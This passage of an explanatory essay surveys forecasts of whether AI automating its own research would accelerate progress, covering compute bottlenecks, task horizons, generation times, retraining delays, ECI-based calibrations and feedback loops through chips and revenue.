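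AI could also waste less compute by catching bugs before a run starts, choosing experiments more carefully and stopping bad ones early. For *AI 2027*, forecasters asked researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of their compute, and Forethought reports the answer as 40%. If each further tenfold cut had the same proportional effect, researchers with a hundredth of their compute would work at 36% of their old pace. A laboratory with a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips would then still do 36 times as much, before any loss from duplicated work.

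Forethought's simulation by Davidson and Houlden starts with AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold. Forethought collects several estimates of how much faster software would improve.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers, asked for the total effect | 10 times |
| The same researchers, asked about each source of gains | 28 times |
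| Interviews about working with less compute | 21 times |
| Simple economic model | 15 times |

In the economic model, labour and experimental compute have equal weight at σ = 1, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by a factor of only 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work. Together, the two changes speed up progress by a factor of about 15.

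Forethought's median estimate is an eightfold speed-up in software progress, with a range from 2 to 32 times, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. A 900-fold increase in labour is almost ten doublings, while an eightfold speed-up is three, so each doubling of labour makes software progress about 24% faster at the median and between 7% and 42% faster across the range. These numbers are largely judgements, but even at the optimistic end, doubling labour falls far short of doubling the pace of progress.

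Researchers can test some ideas without training a model. A mathematician can prove that a new method of multiplying matrices is correct, and an engineer can time it on a chip. Ord mentions that AI has already found such a method. Researchers can also test changes to prompts and scaffolds on an existing model. However, such ideas are only part of research, so Amdahl's law limits how much they can help. Their effects can also be small. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose algorithmic discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%.

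### How much of the horizon comes from compute

Compute also limits how large a model a company can train. To find out how much that matters for task horizons, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. Over a range of about four orders of magnitude, the horizon grew roughly in proportion to

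(training compute)^0.454

Doubling the compute makes the time horizon 37% longer, so doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute. The researchers inferred many of these horizons from benchmark scores instead of running METR's full tests. For the largest models, each doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by somewhat less.

In this model, an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about 1.8 times a year, which would take about 16 times as much effective compute each year. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, so better algorithms must have accounted for the remaining factor of 3.5 (95% interval 2 to 37).

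From these figures, Tadepalli calculates that software supplied about 1.8 of the 4 yearly doublings of effective compute, or 46%, with a range of 31% to 71%. He gets 52% and 40% with two other methods.

If training compute stopped growing and software kept improving at its old pace, the horizon would double about every 450 days instead of every 207. AI would have to speed up software progress by a factor of about 2.2 to keep the horizon doubling every 207 days. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because past software gains came partly from growth in research staff and experimental compute.

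If technology means training efficiency, the slope of 0.454 also implies that p, the exponent that links the horizon to technology, is about 0.45. Under full automation, and if research effort rises in proportion to training efficiency, effort would grow 4.6-fold each time software alone doubled the horizon. The earlier illustration gave growth of only 18% to 45%, because it credited software with all the growth in horizons and assumed that technology doubled once a year. So effort could much more than double when the horizon doubles, but software alone would take a long time to double the horizon.

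### If compute growth slows

In their model for forecasting horizons, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input that improves algorithms. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency and the horizon then both grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, they do too.

The forecast combines this with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply growth at about the past rate until around 2028 and slower growth afterwards. It puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the doublings they need fall in the slow period.

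The forecasts are sensitive to whether the compute curve flattens at the top. A one-week horizon comes two years late if the curve is a straight line, and seven years late if each further increase in compute helps less than the last.

Whitfill and colleagues state that their assumption about algorithms rules out a software explosion from the start, so the delays are not evidence against one. When they add human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of human researchers grows slowly. AI labour could grow much faster, and would then matter far more unless experiments were indispensable.

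The dates are also outdated. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025. At the 2019 to 2025 pace, that would have grown to about eight hours by April 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that month was at least 16 hours. A slowdown in compute growth could still cause long delays, but from a later starting point.

### Why a fixed wait rules out infinity

Suppose AI systems always need a month to produce their successors. After a year, they have produced twelve new generations. Even if each generation is ten million times as capable as the last, twelve finite improvements give a finite result, and the same is true at every later date.

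Ord calls the duration of one pass the generation time. Capability can become infinite by some date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the passes take a month, half a month, a third of a month, a quarter and so on, their total grows without limit, so only finitely many fit before any date. If the first pass takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two months.

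Under his theorem, capability passes every finite level by some finite date if and only if infinitely many passes fit into a finite time and the gains from those passes add up without limit. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of his examples, each pass multiplies capability by 2^A, which is extremely fast growth, but the nth pass takes 1/n as long as the first, and capability stays finite at every finite date. In another, the nth pass adds only 1/n to capability but takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, and capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

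The simplified form of Solomonoff's loop satisfies both conditions because faster computers shorten the wait. Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as improving a scaffold, take seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making lithography could take decades.

### Squaring capability every three months

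Capability can grow very fast even if there is a minimum time between generations. Suppose capability starts at 2 on some scale, and each generation takes three months and squares the capability of the previous one.

| Months | Capability | Gain in the last three months | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 times | 3 months |
| 6 | 16 | 4 times | 6 to 7 weeks |
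| 9 | 256 | 16 times | 23 days |
| 12 | 65,536 | 256 times | 11 days |
| 15 | about 4.3 billion | 65,536 times | 6 days |

The doubling time halves with each generation, but the number of doublings per generation doubles, so every generation still takes three months. Capability therefore grows faster than any exponential, yet the curve has no vertical asymptote, that is, no date at which capability would become infinite. The Solomonoff series does have an asymptote, because each shorter period contains only one doubling and the periods add up to a finite total.

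Ord warns against judging an intelligence explosion by its doubling time, because that measure combines how long each generation of improvement takes with how much it achieves. Suppose a company's AI capability grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Progress would be accelerating, but even if the pattern continued forever, capability would be finite at every date. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

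The equation dA/dt = A log A describes the same kind of growth without separate steps. If A grows from a thousand to a million, its logarithm doubles, so the rate of progress, measured as (dA/dt)/A, also doubles. Under dA/dt = A², this rate would rise a thousandfold over the same range, and A would reach infinity at a finite date. Under dA/dt = A, the rate would not rise. With A log A, the time it takes to square A stays constant. If that time is three months, the curve passes through every point in the table.

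Such growth could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because it avoids infinity. Ord concedes that only a narrow range of smooth equations produces such growth, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily move growth outside that range. Once each pass takes a minimum time, however, all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite.

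### The length of a training run

Three months is a realistic generation time for a loop that trains each model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much such training would delay an explosion after full automation. In its spreadsheet model, if the initial training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme. If the initial run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long, and more than seven months.

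According to the note, retraining slows the acceleration but does not stop it. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in 100 days or an equally good one in 50. It can therefore use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Cutting a run from 100 days to one would take a hundredfold gain in efficiency, or nearly seven doublings, that could otherwise have gone into making the model more capable.

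In the later simulation, Davidson and Houlden found a much smaller effect. If software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, accounting for retraining raises that to six, because one doubling goes into shortening the training runs. Forethought's estimate of the probability that three years of AI progress will happen in one year hardly changes. The two results differ because the simulation assumes that training runs have already become short by the time AI takes over all the research. If companies are still doing three-month runs at that point, the spreadsheet's longer delays seem more realistic.

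Companies can also improve a model repeatedly after its main training, through more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or better scaffolds. If each round took two weeks, a company could complete about six in the time one three-month training run takes. Eth and Davidson likewise find possible ways around both long training runs and experiments that need a lot of compute.

How much these short loops can achieve is uncertain. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to soon run out of improvements if the underlying model doesn't change. Forethought also acknowledges that the gains may diminish strongly while the base model stays the same. If so, short loops would speed up progress between big training runs but not replace those runs.

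### A lower rate or a ceiling

Scarce experiments reduce what each doubling of AI labour achieves from the beginning. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight and σ is one, doubling labour adds only half a doubling of research input. The break-even value of e × r then rises from 1 to 2. Forethought's median values give r = 2.4 before this correction, so with e = 1 the loop still accelerates. If experiments had a weight of 60%, the break-even value would be 2.5 and progress would slow. If σ is below one, the return on each doubling of labour shrinks further as labour grows, until research input reaches its ceiling.

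Holding training compute fixed slows the growth of horizons by removing a source of growth outside the loop. Each doubling of software still has the same effect as before, so this limit alone doesn't determine whether software progress accelerates.

A minimum generation time matters little until the loop gets close to it, and then it limits the number of passes in a year. For example, if every pass doubles capability and the generation time falls from a year to three months, growth rises from twofold to 16-fold a year and stays there. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth accelerates while passes get shorter, then continues at a faster exponential rate, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit on capability. The maximum speed could still be very high. If AI research stayed at ten times its human-only pace, each year would bring a decade of progress.

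## Whether the whole loop compounds

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give each of these steps an elasticity. With computing power and human staff held constant, the loop accelerates by itself if

(returns to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

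This is the earlier condition e × r > 1, with e split into two parts. Existing data give rough values for the returns to research and for how capability responds to efficiency. Nobody has good data on how effort responds to capability, so the paper calculates how strong that response would have to be for the condition to hold.

### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in ECI points. Across models, each 1% increase in training compute is associated with about 0.065 more points, and they assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They set the returns to research at one because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and experimental compute.

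With returns of one, the loop is at the threshold for compounding when a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a 1% gain in research effort. A 1% efficiency gain adds only 0.065 points, so a full point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would be past the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

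The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and the paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (the largest training runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
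| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 14% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate is hard to fit with the other numbers. At 0.065 points for each 1%, it would add 15 points a year to the index, which is about as much as the index has recently risen from all causes, leaving no room for a contribution from larger training runs. A threefold gain fits better, because together with training compute that grows four- to fivefold a year, it would add 16 to 18 points.

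Research inputs may also be more than tripling each year now that companies run so many coding agents. If inputs quadruple while efficiency still triples, the threshold rises to 19%.

### The estimate of nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point has recently been worth about 9% more output. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies about a fourfold gain when compounded. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output.

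In the break-even condition, e is then about 0.56. With λ and β both equal to one, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.36 times as long as the one before if staff and computing power stopped growing.

The 9% figure is uncertain because the fourfold gain is self-reported and refers to Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If output only doubled, each point would be worth 4%. For each point to be worth 15% on average, output would have had to rise more than ninefold.

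Research also needs experiments, so research effort rises by less than labour does. By one estimate in the paper, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort responds to labour in that proportion, a fourfold gain in labour raises it only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points made staff only 30% more productive, the other eight would have to supply the remaining factor of 3.1, which is 15% per point and right at the threshold. Nobody has published a series of surveys that would show whether this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

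The paper also suggests a method that doesn't rely on surveys. A company can get more AI labour by using a better model or running more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 imply that one ECI point is equivalent to running 16 to 35% more copies. If the company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how strongly research responds to additional AI labour.

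Multiplying the two shows that, even at the favourable end, a point raises research effort by 15% only if the company spends about half of its research budget on running AI. At the unfavourable end, it would have to spend the whole budget. No company publishes this share, but it is probably growing fast. As it grows, each improvement in the models affects more of the research, which is one reason to expect the loop to strengthen.

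In their note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### From index points to horizons

Rough arithmetic can convert the 15% and the 9% into task horizons. The index has recently risen about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling corresponds to a rise of about five points. The table also includes two of METR's measured doubling times.

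| Time for the horizon to double | ECI points per doubling | Rise in research productivity needed | Rise at 9% a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 3.7 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 5 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 131 days | 5.4 | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |

With a four-month doubling time, research speed must almost exactly double with each doubling of capability to break even. The match is a coincidence of units, since with an 89-day doubling time a 1.7-fold rise would be enough. The doubling time changes how many points each doubling covers, but the estimate falls short in every row because it is 9% per point and breaking even takes 15%.

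Whitfill and colleagues estimate that doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute, which makes the threshold much higher. If software had to supply all of that, and returns to research are one, research effort would have to rise 4.6-fold per doubling. The table implies only about a twofold rise because horizons have recently grown faster, relative to compute, than that older relationship predicts. A 1.5-fold rise is too small by either estimate.

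### More tasks and cheaper labour

Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over more research tasks at its recent pace. In his model, the loop accelerates only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough and the cost of running it on tasks it can already do falls fast enough.

Greater efficiency and the ability to do new tasks can't make up for each other. If AI needs less computing power but learns few new tasks, a company can run huge numbers of AI researchers, but they end up waiting for people to do the rest of the work. If AI learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more of the work. Tadepalli compares efficiency to population growth because it adds new AI researchers when the number of chips is fixed.

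He expresses each condition as a return, which must be greater than one. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. With continuous yearly rates of 0.92 (about 2.5-fold a year) and 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), it is

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research effort cuts the cost of running AI by a factor of about 2.1, slightly more than the factor of two needed for the loop to compound.

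The capability return uses his mapping from horizons to the share of work that only people can do. He starts with the growth rate of the horizon (1.93, a doubling every 131 days), takes the 46% of it that he attributes to software, and multiplies by the tail index k. He divides the result by the growth of research effort and by 1 − σ, since a shortage of people matters less if tasks can substitute for each other:

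(1.93 × 0.46 × 1.31) / (0.86 × 0.39) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli reports 3.45; the difference is due to rounding. Each doubling of research effort therefore multiplies the ceiling that human tasks place on research by about 11. Actual research rises much less because AI labour is limited.

The lower return determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, so in the central case efficiency is the constraint. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

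| Change to the central case | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Horizon doubles every 89 days | 1.07 | 5.1 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days | 1.07 | 2.3 |
| More of the work in long tasks (k = 0.52) | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| Tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 1.07 | 1.3 |
| Experimental compute counted as research input | 0.80 | 2.6 |

The horizon's doubling time has no effect on the efficiency return. Even if the horizon doubled every 89 days, the loop would remain barely above break-even, because AI labour would not become cheaper any faster. The capability return could still fall below break-even if several inputs were unfavourable together. For example, it is about 0.5 when k = 0.52 and σ = 0.

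The data on efficiency are also the weakest. Tadepalli combines four estimates, with yearly rates from 0.09 to 1.17. The highest comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. It measures the right quantity, the cost of running a model, but covers only a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025. The lowest counts only improvements in training that help at every scale. He gives half the weight to the price estimate and a sixth to each of the others. Equal weights would lower the efficiency return to 0.92, and the central case would no longer accelerate.

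To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of draws. Only the efficiency return was below one in another 37%, and only the capability return was in 7%. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

The 49% is the share of draws that produced an intelligence explosion, from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. Nobody knows how likely each value in those ranges is, and the data describe past AI development. The share also depends heavily on the speed of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

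The finding that efficiency is the more likely constraint is more robust, because slower or faster growth in research effort changes both returns by the same factor. In the central case, a drop of about 6% in the efficiency return would stop the acceleration, no matter how fast horizons grew.

### How large the speed-up could be

Forethought's simulation by Davidson and Houlden starts with AI that can do all AI research and estimates how much AI progress would speed up. It gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%.

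Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They credit software with half of total AI progress, so making three years of total progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements.

Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial eightfold jump in the pace of software progress. If progress stayed at that pace, without compounding, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress. The feedback is weak by comparison. With the median values, each doubling of software is at first only about 3% quicker than the last.

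The weak feedback follows from a long chain of judgements about the returns to research. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They raise it to 4 to account for smarter AI and for improvements after the main training, cut it to 1.7 to account for fixed hardware, and lower it to 1.2 because returns fall as software improves. Each step is defensible, but a slightly different judgement at any step would decide whether progress speeds up or slows down.

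How long an acceleration could last depends on how much better software can get. The authors guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limits, though they call those limits a massive remaining uncertainty. They assume that the first AI to automate research will need 100 to a million times as much computation to learn as a person does in a lifetime, and that human learning is far from optimal. The estimated chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 18% to 32% in a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, initial returns are higher, and software has more room to improve.

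These chances are all conditional on full automation happening and nobody slowing the work down. A METR survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, had no such condition. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. The two sets of numbers are compatible if full automation by 2029 is unlikely.

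### Loops through chips and money

The analysis so far is for a fixed number of chips. But AI can help design better chips and build more of them, and companies can spend AI revenue on more computing power. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives each of three loops a chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops more likely to accelerate are also slower, because they involve factories.

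Several loops can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. Suppose that doubling the level of software raises the yearly gain in software by 0.8 of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.74. The gain then grows less than the level does, so the percentage growth rate falls. Now suppose that the same holds for chips, and that doubling either technology also raises the yearly gain in the other by 0.3 of a doubling. When both double, each yearly gain rises by 1.1 doublings, or a factor of about 2.14, so both growth rates rise.

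Davidson and colleagues derive a general condition of this kind for a whole economy. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. But the simulation assumes that all software research is automated at the start, and the singularity is a property of the equations, subject to the same reservations as Solomonoff's infinity. The simulation does show that the whole loop could still compound if the software loop alone were slightly below break-even.

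Cunningham and colleagues note that a version of the economic loop already operates inside individual companies, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. This can speed up AI progress long before AI visibly affects the whole economy. They leave this loop out of their calibration, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. The company-level loop also depends on power, land and public consent, and local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

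### Narrow accelerations and spurts

AI could accelerate its own research without becoming more useful at much else. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and many of those are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the economy.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles 10% faster each time, but each doubling adds 20% less to broad capabilities than the one before. Algorithmic progress then accelerates, while the pace of broad progress falls by 12% with every doubling (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). This could happen if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms can't supply.

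A narrow acceleration might include mathematics and much of programming as well as AI research. It would raise scores on the ECI and on METR's tasks, since both favour work that a computer can mark, so those measures could make the acceleration look broader than it was. It might also broaden over time, because an AI that was good only at optimization could still discover a method that lets models learn from far less data, which would help with everything.

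An acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the total only to 1.98, and further progress then depends on improving the other part. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as efficient.

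A METR experiment from July 2026 gives some evidence of such limits. It compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money in speeding up the training of a small language model. Interviews with contributors suggested that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that running more AI labour currently does little to strengthen the loop. The agents' curve comes from one run on one problem that people had already optimized heavily, so it is weaker evidence about problems that nobody has worked on.

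### Data and assumptions

Cunningham and colleagues use returns to research of 1, almost the same as Tadepalli's 1.07. Their answers sound different because they describe different periods. The 9% measures how much better models help now, while people still do or direct most of the work. Tadepalli's returns describe a distant stage when AI does nearly everything and research effort grows as fast as AI labour. Both calculations could be right, since the loop could be too weak today and still reach break-even later.

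Better data could settle other differences. Besides how their research budgets break down, companies know how much computing power their recent models took to train and how their staff's output changes when a new model arrives. Those figures would narrow the ranges for efficiency growth and the value of an ECI point, and most would not require new experiments.

Company records cannot resolve the differences that come from the models' structure, such as how they treat experimental compute. Tadepalli leaves it out, Davidson and Houlden assume that labour can partly replace it, and Cunningham and colleagues combine it with labour in a single measure of effort.

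All three calibrations also assume that better algorithms can substitute for more training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which an algorithm helps only as far as the training run is large enough to exploit it. AI researchers on fixed hardware could then keep inventing better methods, but capability would stop rising until someone built more chips. Much past progress, including the transformer, does seem to have depended on scale in this way.

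The same appendix contains a good reply. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to get larger. Researchers who knew that their hardware would not grow would look for methods that suit it, as university laboratories do now. Nobody knows how well they would succeed, because no leading company has had to try.
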